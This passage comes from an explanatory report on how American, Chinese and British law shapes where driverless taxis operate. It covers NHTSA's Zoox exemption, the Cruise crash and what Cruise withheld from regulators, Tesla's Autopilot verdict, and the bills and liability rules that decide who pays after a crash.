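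Zoox applied for a temporary exemption on 22 August 2025, and NHTSA asked for public comments the following March, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026). The agency announced its approval on 30 July 2026, just over 11 months after the application. NHTSA (2026) excused the vehicle from parts of eight standards, those on windscreen defrosting, windscreen wiping, lights, rear visibility, brakes, glazing, and two kinds of protection for people inside. Zoox was the first company to get such an exemption for a passenger vehicle without manual controls. Cruise had sought one for its Origin shuttle but never received it, InsideEVs notes.

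| | Demonstration exemption | Commercial exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Term | August 2025 to August 2026 | 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 |
| Vehicles | Listed vehicles only, at first no more than 50 at a time | Up to 2,500 a year |
| Fares | None | Yes, with state and local approval |
| Area | Named routes and areas | Zoox must publish maps of where it operates |
| Changes to operation | Zoox asks permission for each | NHTSA can widen an "Operational Authorization" |

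Zoox had 105 vehicles in July 2026, so it could expand its fleet more than twentyfold in the first year without reaching the cap of 2,500 vehicles a year. The cap would matter more if Amazon met its eventual goal of building as many as 10,000 a year.

Zoox can't sell the vehicles to the public, and all its remote operators must be in the United States, Carrier Management (2026) reports. Waymo, which has assistants in the Philippines, faces no such federal rule because it has no exemption to which NHTSA could attach conditions. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* lists further conditions for Zoox. The company must stay off the road in bad weather, report on its operations every month, and tell the agency about major changes to software or hardware. It must also be able to halt the whole fleet if NHTSA identifies an imminent danger and orders a halt.

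An Operational Authorization sets the scope of the service. NHTSA can expand it as the software improves, or suspend it, without repeating the whole exemption process. According to Baker Donelson's analysis, the agency had found the old process too slow for automated vehicles and poorly suited to overseeing how they operate.

### Evidence and objections

Morrison told Reuters that the systems on the vehicle "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", but that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would operate appropriately. Engineers can measure whether a car without a brake pedal stops as quickly as a car with one, but testing whether the software brakes when it should is much harder, and NHTSA has no standard for it. The monthly reports and the power to halt the fleet partly substitute for one.

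Cyclists, conservative women's groups, road safety organisations and disability rights groups supported the exemption, according to Reason. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, also supported it in its *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*, provided that the vehicle met NHTSA's safety requirements.

ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that Peter Kurdock, the general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, complained that there "was no data behind the promises". This is hard for an outsider to judge because Zoox asked NHTSA to keep parts of its application confidential, so the public saw only redacted versions of the application, its appendices and Zoox's answers to the agency's questions. NHTSA may have had good evidence that its critics couldn't see, but in that case the public comment period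 was a weak check on the safety claim.

The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, a federation of transport unions, made a more detailed case against the exemption in *Zoox Must Adhere to National Roadway Safety Standards* (2026). The unions feared that passengers might be unable to get out after a failure and that hackers might interfere with the controls. They also found too little detail about the places, weather and traffic in which the vehicle could drive safely. If NHTSA granted the exemption anyway, they wanted Zoox to keep control of the vehicles and to get approval before changing where or how the vehicles operated. The ban on sales and the Operational Authorizations partly meet these two requests.

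The unions objected more broadly to "governing by exemption". They argued that if NHTSA approved Zoox's exemption, its terms would become the standard for everyone without the open process that a general rule requires. Reason, a libertarian magazine, similarly feared that oversight designed to evolve with Zoox's technology would favour Zoox over later entrants. Both complaints are fair, but refusing the exemption would have kept Zoox from charging fares until NHTSA finished rewriting the standards.

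Zoox planned to start charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026, according to *Amazon’s Zoox cleared for paid rides in steering-wheel-free robotaxis* (Vimal, 2026). In California it still needed permits from the same two state agencies as Waymo.

### Crash reports and recalls

Other federal powers apply to every driverless company, whether or not its cars have pedals. Under the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021, companies must report crashes that involve automated driving. These include crashes where someone dies or is seriously injured, a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag inflates or a vehicle needs towing.

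NHTSA can also investigate a suspected defect and press for a recall. In July 2026 Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles for a software update because they might not detect heavy smoke, particularly at an active emergency. The recall followed Morrison's letter to driverless-car companies about interference with emergency crews. NHTSA approved the commercial exemption by the end of the month, which could look lenient, though the update covered the whole fleet.

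Regulators mostly use these powers after something has gone wrong. The powers can affect where cars drive, as when Waymo took its cars off freeways, but a recall corrects a fault and doesn't set a service area.

### New standards for hardware and driving

In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for a manual brake pedal in vehicles that no human will ever drive. These vehicles would still have to brake as well as other vehicles do. The proposal was pending at the end of July. The agency had also proposed changes to the rules on gear shifting, wipers and defrosters, and planned others for mirrors, lights and controls. A further proposal in October would drop more unneeded manual controls and allow special lights to identify a vehicle that is driving itself, according to *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (Garner-Bunch, 2026).

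Once these changes are complete, individual vehicles may no longer need exemptions, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Tesla would benefit, since its Cybercab also lacks manual controls. But if a new Zoox vehicle met the revised standards, NHTSA could no longer use an exemption to cap production, require maps or keep remote staff in the United States. Removing the pedal rule would also remove most federal oversight of how Zoox drives, unless something replaced it.

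The planned replacement is a set of tests for "behavioral competencies", driving skills that a company can show its software has. Morrison wants to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The law requires objective standards, so a maker must be able to tell for certain whether its vehicle passes. Such a standard is straightforward to write for stopping distance, but a test for emergency scenes would have to specify where the fire engine stands, how thick the smoke is and what a firefighter's hand signals look like. A company could then train its software to pass that test without making it handle other emergencies well.

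NHTSA is funding a $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE International to gather data for the standards. The project runs for three years from mid-2026, past the end of Trump's term, so the first tests may be fairly basic. Companies would certify for themselves that their cars pass, as they do for brakes.

The agency also changed Part 555 so that an exemption can cover vehicles built before it took effect. That could matter to Zoox, whose permission to run its existing vehicles as a demonstration was due to expire on 4 August 2026. Another applicant, Robomart, wants an exemption for a low-speed vehicle with no driver on board.

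### Warning triangles for driverless trucks

Trucks have an additional federal regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which oversees the companies and people that operate them. One of its rules requires someone to place reflective triangles or flares around a truck that has stopped on the road, so a truck with nobody in it can't comply.

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, asked in 2023 to use flashing beacons on the cab instead of warning triangles. The agency refused in December 2024 because the application gave too little detail about the devices and too little data to justify an exemption for the whole industry (FMCSA, 2024). Aurora sued, and then announced in October 2025 that the Department of Transportation had given it permission, according to Land Line. A three-month waiver followed in July 2026. *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace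 warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that the agency granted a five-year exemption that October. *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) explains that the exemption covers Aurora and other companies that meet the conditions for Level 4 trucks, but not ordinary trucks. A trade association of independent truck drivers questioned whether beacons are as safe as triangles.

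The dispute lasted about three years, even though it had nothing to do with how well the trucks drive. Minor rules that assume a human driver can hold back driverless vehicles as much as major ones. The outcome also depended partly on politics, since a new administration took office between the refusal and the approval.

### The SELF DRIVE Act

Congress could replace much of this case-by-case work. The SELF DRIVE Act, which the Republican congressman Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would require a "safety case" for every automated driving system from Level 3 upwards, in which the maker sets out claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case must describe the operational design domain and explain how the software recognises its limits, obeys local traffic laws and responds to emergency vehicles and school buses. Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE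 Act of 2026* (2026) reproduces the text.

A safety case is more demanding than today's rules, but it isn't a permit. The maker writes it and gives it to NHTSA when the agency asks, so a company could start selling rides before any official had read it. The value of a safety case would therefore depend on how closely NHTSA checked it.

The bill would stop federal standards from requiring manual controls in a vehicle that only software will drive, as long as passengers could tell it to stop and then get out safely. It would also replace the Standing General Order for automated vehicles with a national crash database. Companies would have to report their mileage every quarter for at least the first five years, which would let outsiders calculate crash rates if NHTSA published the figures. They would generally have 30 days to report a crash, whereas NHTSA gave Zoox one business day under the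 demonstration exemption.

A House subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11 on 10 February, according to The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that the parties on the full Energy and Commerce Committee still had no agreement by June. The committee did pass a separate car safety bill, but without any major provisions on driverless vehicles. Baker Donelson's analysis, written after the Zoox decision, describes the efforts in Congress as stalled. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

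Trucks have had an easier time. In May another House committee voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill that would require a safety case for driverless trucks. The bill's test is stricter in one respect, because a truck would have to be at least as safe as one with a human driver. The bill would also require a human on board trucks with hazardous cargo and vehicles that mainly carry children. Time remote drivers spend monitoring a truck would count towards the legal limit on their driving hours.

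### State powers and the right to sue

The SELF DRIVE Act would stop states from prohibiting, "in whole or in part", the sale or introduction into commerce of a driverless vehicle whose maker has a safety case. It would also stop states from demanding their own crash reports. States would still control traffic laws, registration, inspections, insurance and congestion management.

The bill's effect on existing state rules is unclear. A company might argue that California's permits partly prohibit its cars, since it can't use them there without approval. California could reply that the bill protects the right to sell a car, and that deciding who may drive on a public road is a matter of traffic law. A cap on fleet size like the one in the D.C. bill might survive as congestion management. Courts would probably have to decide, and a broad reading would remove the main official limits on where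 driverless taxis operate.

Briceno (2026) reports in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* that the bill's supporters want national standards to override restrictions in individual states. In testimony to Congress, the Center for Auto Safety (2026), a consumer group, called this assertion of federal authority broad and unnecessary. States could also lose power before the federal government had much to replace their rules with, because NHTSA would have until September 2027 to write its standard for safety cases, and its own driving tests may take longer.

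Injured people would keep the right to sue, because the bill provides that compliance doesn't exempt a company from liability at common law (law made by judges' decisions). Federal car law already had a similar provision when the Supreme Court decided *Geier v. American Honda* in 2000, but the court still blocked a lawsuit over a missing airbag because it conflicted with a federal standard that deliberately gave carmakers a choice of restraints. A driverless company might try the same argument if NHTSA's future standards let it choose how to drive safely, but it would have more trouble basing that argument on a safety case it wrote itself.

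*Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (Carney, 2026) calls the industry that profits from crash injuries the biggest obstacle to safer cars. That doesn't fit well with the state votes of early 2026, in which organised labour was the most effective opponent.

### How far federal law limits where cars drive

Federal law does not limit where most driverless taxis can drive. NHTSA restricts Zoox to certain places, but its 105 vehicles were about 3% of the combined Zoox and Waymo fleets in mid-2026. The restrictions exist only because the vehicles lack pedals, wipers and mirrors. With those parts, the same software could have driven on the same streets without any federal conditions. This is odd, because a pedestrian's safety depends much more on the software than on whether the car has pedals.

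Federal law has more influence over which cars companies build and how quickly they can earn money from them than over where the cars drive. Waymo got permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco in August 2023, while Zoox was still giving free rides there in July 2026. Differences in software or Zoox's small fleet may explain some of that gap, but Waymo also avoided a long federal process by using cars with ordinary controls. The design rules therefore help explain why Waymo is ahead of Zoox, but not why both companies keep to set areas.

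## Cruise, Tesla and the cost of a crash

Waymo keeps to set areas even in Florida, where companies don't have to apply for each new zone. One possible reason is fear of the consequences of a bad crash. Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors (GM), is the clearest example of how severe those consequences can be. One crash in October 2023 took its cars off the road, and GM gave up on the business 14 months later. Tesla, by contrast, still sells driver assistance for use on almost any road, despite many lawsuits over crashes in which a human was legally the driver.

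### The crash of 2 October 2023

San Francisco officials had already complained that Cruise's cars blocked streets and got in the way of emergency crews. In August 2023, a week after California's CPUC let the company expand paid driverless rides, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, injuring a passenger. The state's DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the October crash from two reports Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by technical investigators. At 9:29 p.m. an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

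| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk. The Cruise car is doing about 5.5 mph and accelerating. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane. The car has reached about 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in front of the Nissan. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking. |
| −0.8 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it. |
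| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands it to brake and steer. |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her. |
| 1.8 | The car stops. A twentieth of a second later it starts to pull over. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |

The Nissan's driver caused the first collision and fled. Cruise described its own car's impact as unavoidable, but its technical investigators found that the car would have missed the woman if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Few people could react that quickly, but software is supposed to react faster than people. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software had also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that could cross, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. Koopman adds that the car may have broken California law by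 speeding up towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

The car dragged the woman because a safety feature in Cruise's software made it pull out of traffic to stop after the collision. The software had misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact and lost track of her, although a camera showed her lower legs throughout. The car stopped early only because a wheel was slipping against her body. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

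Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. If it had waited briefly for their advice, the woman would probably have been spared the worst of her injuries. Koopman suspects that Cruise's designers wanted the car to move quickly because people had complained about stranded vehicles. If so, pressure to stop blocking traffic made this crash worse, and regulators who now press Waymo on the same problem face a similar trade-off.

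### What Cruise told the authorities

By 3:45 the next morning, someone had written on Cruise's internal chat that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees, including the chief executive, knew this by the time the company briefed regulators and the press that day.

Regulators, city officials and journalists got different accounts of the crash from Cruise. San Francisco officials watched the full video and discussed the dragging. The DMV says that Cruise didn't disclose the dragging and that the department learned of it from another agency. Quinn Emanuel's report attributes this partly to a poor internet connection during the DMV meeting. NHTSA received the full video, but Cruise did not discuss the dragging with its officials and left it out of the crash reports it filed on 3 and 11 October. Journalists saw a video that ended at the moment of impact.

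Quinn Emanuel blamed this on poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no conclusive evidence that senior leaders knew about the dragging on the night it happened. Smith (2024), a law scholar, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out GM's. The investigators also did not interview DMV staff, so most of what is known about the disputed meeting comes from Cruise.

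### Penalties for the crash and for withholding facts

| Date | Consequence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits | Unsafe cars and misrepresented information |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 cars | The software's response after a collision |
| By early 2024 | Chief executive and others leave; Cruise cuts 24% of its workforce | Both |
| May 2024 | Press reports of a settlement with the woman for $8 million to $12 million | Her injuries |
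| June 2024 | CPUC penalty of $112,500 | Withheld information |
| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA penalty of $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| 14 November 2024 | Federal criminal fine of $500,000 | A false report |
| 10 December 2024 | GM stops funding driverless taxis | Cost and competition, according to GM |

The three government penalties total about $2.1 million, and all were for what Cruise reported or left out. No authority fined Cruise for hitting or dragging the woman. The direct costs of the crash were the settlement and the recall.

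The suspension, which cost Cruise far more than the fines, is harder to classify. The DMV gave both reasons, and they overlap because the fact Cruise withheld was also the strongest evidence that its cars were dangerous. Koopman says the failure to disclose was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down. The DMV's response to the fire engine collision offers some support for this, since it asked Cruise only to shrink its fleet. But the woman's injuries in October were much worse, so a suspension might have followed even if Cruise had been open from the start.

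GM's withdrawal also had more than one cause. GM had spent over $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, and it cited the time and money needed to expand the business in an increasingly competitive market. No regulator ordered GM to stop, and Cruise had resumed testing with safety drivers. But Cruise had lost more than a year of driverless service while Waymo grew, which made further spending harder to justify. A company deciding how fast to expand would reasonably worry more about losing its permits and its owner's funding than about the size of a fine.

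### Who counts as the driver

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, faced the criminal charge after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, was walking a bicycle across a dark road. Federal investigators found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path. Uber also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Vasquez was looking away from the road, and the investigators concluded that her phone had distracted her.

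Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. Arizona prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her job was to watch the road, so her failure to do so fitted a familiar offence. Building a criminal case from the decisions of many Uber engineers and managers would have been much harder, even though those decisions had made the car more dependent on her attention.

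A driverless taxi has nobody in Vasquez's position, and states differ on who or what counts as its operator. In Florida it is the automated driving system, while in Texas it is the system's owner for the purposes of traffic law. These rules determine who is responsible for a traffic violation, but they don't make it easy to convict anyone of a crime after a death. Even the federal criminal case against Cruise was for a false report, not bad driving. The legal consequences of a driverless car's driving error are therefore mostly civil.

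### Benavides v. Tesla

The most important civil verdict so far concerns a car with a human driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so McGee was still the driver. It limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but he had pressed the accelerator and was doing 62 mph when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

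The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out each side's arguments before the trial. McGee admitted he hadn't been looking and would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. Tesla said this made him the only cause of the crash. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo replied that Tesla's design had encouraged drivers like McGee to stop paying attention, and pointed to two weaknesses.

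One was that Autopilot worked on roads Tesla hadn't designed it for. The owner's manual said its steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a rural two-lane road. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to suitable conditions. The plaintiffs said Cadillac's Super Cruise already did so by geofencing, or using the car's location to decide whether a feature will work.

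The other weakness was the check on the driver's attention. In the three months McGee owned the car, Autopilot locked him out for inattention 23 times, each known as a "strikeout". He often got it back by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. Missy Cummings, the critic of remote assistance for driverless taxis, testified as an expert for the plaintiffs but conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot.

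Tesla replied that, under industry guidance, the driver of a Level 2 car decides where to use the system, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation, but let a jury decide whether the design was defective and the warnings inadequate.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the loss suffered by Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and Tesla's share was $19.5 million. Tesla also owed Angulo $23.1 million, which implies that his total damages were about $70 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and wasn't a defendant.

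The verdict is a poor guide to most Autopilot cases. Juries sided with Tesla in two trials in 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that most people killed in Autopilot crashes were driving the car. In most states, a driver who was 67% to blame would have collected nothing. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, so McGee's mistakes didn't count against them.

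### The appeal and later settlements

Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the federal appeals court had not announced a ruling by early December.

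Business groups argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the verdict imposes an "innovation tax" by punishing Tesla for offering one safety technology without adding others that weren't yet standard. They also warn that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake unnecessarily and be hit from behind. That is a reasonable point about automatic braking, but it doesn't apply to geofencing, because Tesla could have kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads without better hazard detection. If the plaintiffs are right, Cadillac was already limiting its system to suitable roads.

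The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The punitive damages would then be about $128 million. Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that the Constitution limits them to the amount of the compensatory award, roughly $43 million. Tesla could therefore owe anything from nothing to $243 million.

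Since the verdict, Tesla has tended to settle before trial. Around the start of July 2026, news emerged that it had settled with the daughter of Johna Story, a 71-year-old killed on an Arizona highway in November 2023. Story had left her vehicle to direct traffic around a crash caused by sun glare when she was hit by a Model Y using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced Level 2 system. Hers was the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation, according to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. OECD's *Tesla Settles Fatal Autopilot Crash Lawsuit in California* (2026) describes a later settlement over a fatal 2023 crash in California, in which Autopilot allegedly failed to detect a stationary emergency vehicle. The terms of both settlements are secret, so other companies and their insurers can't learn from them what such a crash costs.

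### Liability when nobody drives

The victim of a driverless car crash can sue for negligence, which requires showing that someone owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused harm. Courts judge a human driver by what a reasonable person would have done. If the car was driving itself, the victim might argue that the company tested its software badly or trained its remote staff poorly. A court might also compare the car's behaviour with that of a careful human driver.

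Whether the Cruise car was at fault for the impact depends on the standard used. A human driver could hardly have braked in time, so the car may not have been at fault by that standard, but it was too slow given what its own sensors and brakes could do. The dragging was a failure by either standard, because Cruise's technical investigators accepted that an attentive human would have noticed an impact and stopped to investigate.

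Product liability depends on a defect in the product rather than on anyone's carelessness. Florida, where Benavides was decided, has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary buyer would expect when used as intended or in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and not using that design made the product unreasonably unsafe. The defect need not be the only cause of the injury, but it must be a substantial one.

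Proving a defect requires expert witnesses, which is expensive relative to the compensation for an injury such as a broken arm. With driverless software, a plaintiff may also have to show that a different program would have avoided the crash without causing others, and the company holds most of the data. But a driverless taxi company can't blame its passenger for looking at a phone. If Tesla had been the only party at fault in Benavides, it would have owed about $129 million in compensation instead of $43 million.

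Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and its courts hold carmakers to a standard equivalent to that for manslaughter. Bloom let the jury consider punitive damages because Tesla had been warned and had refused to geofence Autopilot, although it apparently could have. A Florida appeals court had ruled them out in an earlier Autopilot case, where there was less evidence of what Tesla knew. Marquette University Law School notes that the Benavides jury also heard suggestions that Tesla had deleted crash data. Tesla says the court should not have admitted that evidence. If it influenced the award, Tesla was penalized partly for its conduct after the crash, as Cruise was.

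Insurance spreads the cost of ordinary claims. California requires driverless companies to have $5 million of cover or an equivalent guarantee, and Florida requires at least $1 million for driverless taxis. Large companies can carry much of the risk themselves. But both states generally bar companies from insuring against punitive damages for their own misconduct, and insurance can't restore a suspended permit. A driverless fleet is also an unusual risk for an insurer, because one software fault can lead to claims from many cars at once.

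A rough calculation suggests when liability would become a serious obstacle. Suppose that a driverless fleet is involved in 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the human rate used for Waymo, and that the company pays $10 million for every death, whoever caused it:

1.2 / 100,000,000 × $10,000,000 = $0.12 per mile.

A fleet with 80% fewer deaths would pay about 2 cents per mile. If every death cost as much as the Benavides verdict, the first fleet would pay about $2.92 per mile, which few taxi businesses could afford. The calculation leaves out injuries and property damage, which are much more common than deaths. Still, it suggests that ordinary compensation wouldn't keep a company with good software in a small zone, but a real chance of repeated punitive awards might. Driverless taxi companies also lack the legal immunity that protects some military contractors.

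### Tesla's supervised and driverless services

Tesla is a useful test because it offers both supervised and driverless services. Owners can use Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on almost any American road, as long as they supervise it. Tesla's driverless taxis use related software but accept rides only in set areas.

Tesla's taxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and an employee in each. Public rides without an employee followed in January 2026, according to *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper. By June 2026 the driverless service covered the whole Austin metropolitan area, but with only about 20 cars. Tesla had 42 taxis registered in Texas, while Waymo had 577.

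Tesla's robotaxi service has expanded quickly since then. In July it opened in a small part of Miami (Chen, 2026, *Tesla expands robotaxi service to small section of Miami*). By 3 November it was in eight cities in Texas, Florida and California (新浪汽车, 2026, *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营*). Some of those rides may not have been driverless, since Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area had previously carried safety staff. A crowd-sourced count put the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles in early December, including the pedal-free Cybercab (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Coverage can still be thin. Lambert (2026, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*) counted 34 cars for the enlarged Houston zone.

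Regulation explains part of this pattern. Most of Tesla's taxis are in Texas and Florida, which restrict driverless cars less than other states do, whereas California would require permits from two agencies. But Texas doesn't approve driverless services city by city, so Tesla chooses the boundaries of its zones there.

Reliability is the simplest explanation for that choice. Suppose, for illustration, that the software makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles. An attentive owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to correct it about once a year and might think the software excellent. A fleet of 1,300 driverless cars, each covering 100 miles a day, would make 13 such mistakes every day with nobody at the wheel to correct them.

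Some evidence supports this explanation. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the company was waiting for a new version of its software before adding many more taxis. Between July 2025 and April 2026, Tesla's Austin taxis had 17 known crashes, two of which caused minor injuries, even though a safety monitor was on board each time. NHTSA is also investigating whether Full Self-Driving copes with glare, dust and fog. In crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system recognised only just before impact that its cameras couldn't see properly. The inquiry covers 3.2 million Teslas, according to Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash*. Tesla says it has changed the cameras on older vehicles.

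Tesla's driverless cars have not yet driven enough miles to show how safe they are. In September, Tesla announced that they had passed one million miles without a monitor on board, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles but did not make clear whether that included supervised driving. Even if none of those miles were supervised, human drivers in Waymo's cities would have had only about two serious crashes over that distance, too few for a reliable comparison.

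Liability explains better than reliability why the supervised system has so few limits. Tesla let drivers turn on Autopilot's steering feature on roads where its own manual said not to use it. A company guided by reliability alone would have blocked the feature there. Tesla could leave the decision to drivers because they were legally in charge and would usually take most of the blame. Safety could also explain the choice, since the software is safer with an attentive driver than on its own. Tesla maintains that it designed the system to work this way, but McGee's 23 strikeouts suggest that it couldn't count on drivers to pay attention.

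The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because unreliable software also leads to more lawsuits. But Tesla's taxi fleet grew many times over between June and December 2026, while American liability law hardly changed and the Benavides appeal remained undecided. This suggests that liability wasn't the main limit on the fleet in June. Better software is a likely reason for the growth, although Tesla may also have had more cars available or become more willing to take risks.

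## Driverless cars in China and Britain

Permits, design rules and the threat of punitive damages are all part of American law, so they can't explain why driverless taxis operate only in set areas in other countries. China and Britain are useful comparisons because both governments want the industry to grow. Britain has also passed a law that sets out in advance who is legally responsible for a self-driving car.

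### How Chinese cities license driverless taxis

China's national traffic law assumes a human driver. Central ministries therefore set the broad rules for trials, and cities issue the permits. A company usually starts on a test track, then moves to named public roads with a safety driver. It then applies in stages to carry passengers, remove the safety driver and charge fares. Officials call the last stage "demonstration operation", so even a large paid service is formally a trial.

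Guidelines issued by China's Ministry of Transport in December 2023 allow taxis to run without company staff on board only with the city government's consent, and only inside an area the city designates. The guidelines also call for at least one remote safety operator for every three cars.

Some Chinese cities have added their own regulations on liability, which differ in authority and detail. Shenzhen's regulations, in force since August 2022, make the driver liable for a crash, or the owner or manager if the car has no driver. Whoever pays can then claim against the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

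### Fleets and zones

Baidu's Apollo Go is China's largest operator, according to *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). Its main rivals publish more recent fleet figures, Pony AI in *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) and WeRide in *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives the number of cities where Apollo Go operates.

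| Operator | Taxis | Where they run |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Go | More than 1,000 in 2025, probably many more now | 30 cities by October 2026 |
| Pony AI | 2,768 on 30 September 2026 | Includes over 1,000 sq km of Guangzhou, and parts of Shenzhen and Shanghai |
| WeRide | Over 2,300 on 31 October 2026, about 600 of them in the Middle East | In Guangzhou, all of Tianhe and Haizhu districts and the core of Huangpu |

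Pony AI has expanded its service areas piecemeal, much as Waymo has. In Guangzhou, it used to run separate services in the city centre and in Nansha, a district to the south. It obtained a new licence in April 2026 and has since joined the two into one area of more than 1,000 square kilometres (about 390 square miles). That is only about an eighth of Guangzhou, although much of the rest is countryside. In Shanghai, Pony AI has added newly licensed driverless cars in the Pudong district and expects to extend the service to particular neighbourhoods there.

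Money also affects where the cars go. WeRide's taxis in China average 21 rides a day, but more than 90% of its taxi revenue comes from abroad, where at least about a quarter of the fleet operates. Low Chinese fares are a likely reason. In Guangzhou and Shenzhen, each of Pony AI's cars now brings in more than it costs to run, but the company still made an operating loss of $68.7 million in the third quarter. Neither firm has much reason to send cars to distant suburbs, even if a city would allow it.

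Liability for crashes looks like a smaller constraint. Insuring a Pony AI car costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50% in 2025. If liability were what kept the cars in their zones, the premiums should be high. But insurers are pricing only the streets where the cars already drive, so the discount doesn't show what insurance would cost over a wider area.

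Safety is harder to judge than in the United States. In November 2026, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Outsiders can't check this without crash and mileage data like Waymo's.

### Failures and the first Level 3 permits

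Driverless taxis in China have had failures similar to those in America. In August 2025 an Apollo Go car in Chongqing drove into a construction pit, though its passenger was unhurt. That December a driverless taxi in Zhuzhou, in Hunan province, hit two pedestrians, and the service there stopped. On 31 March 2026 around 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in traffic across Wuhan, some with people inside. The police blamed a system failure.

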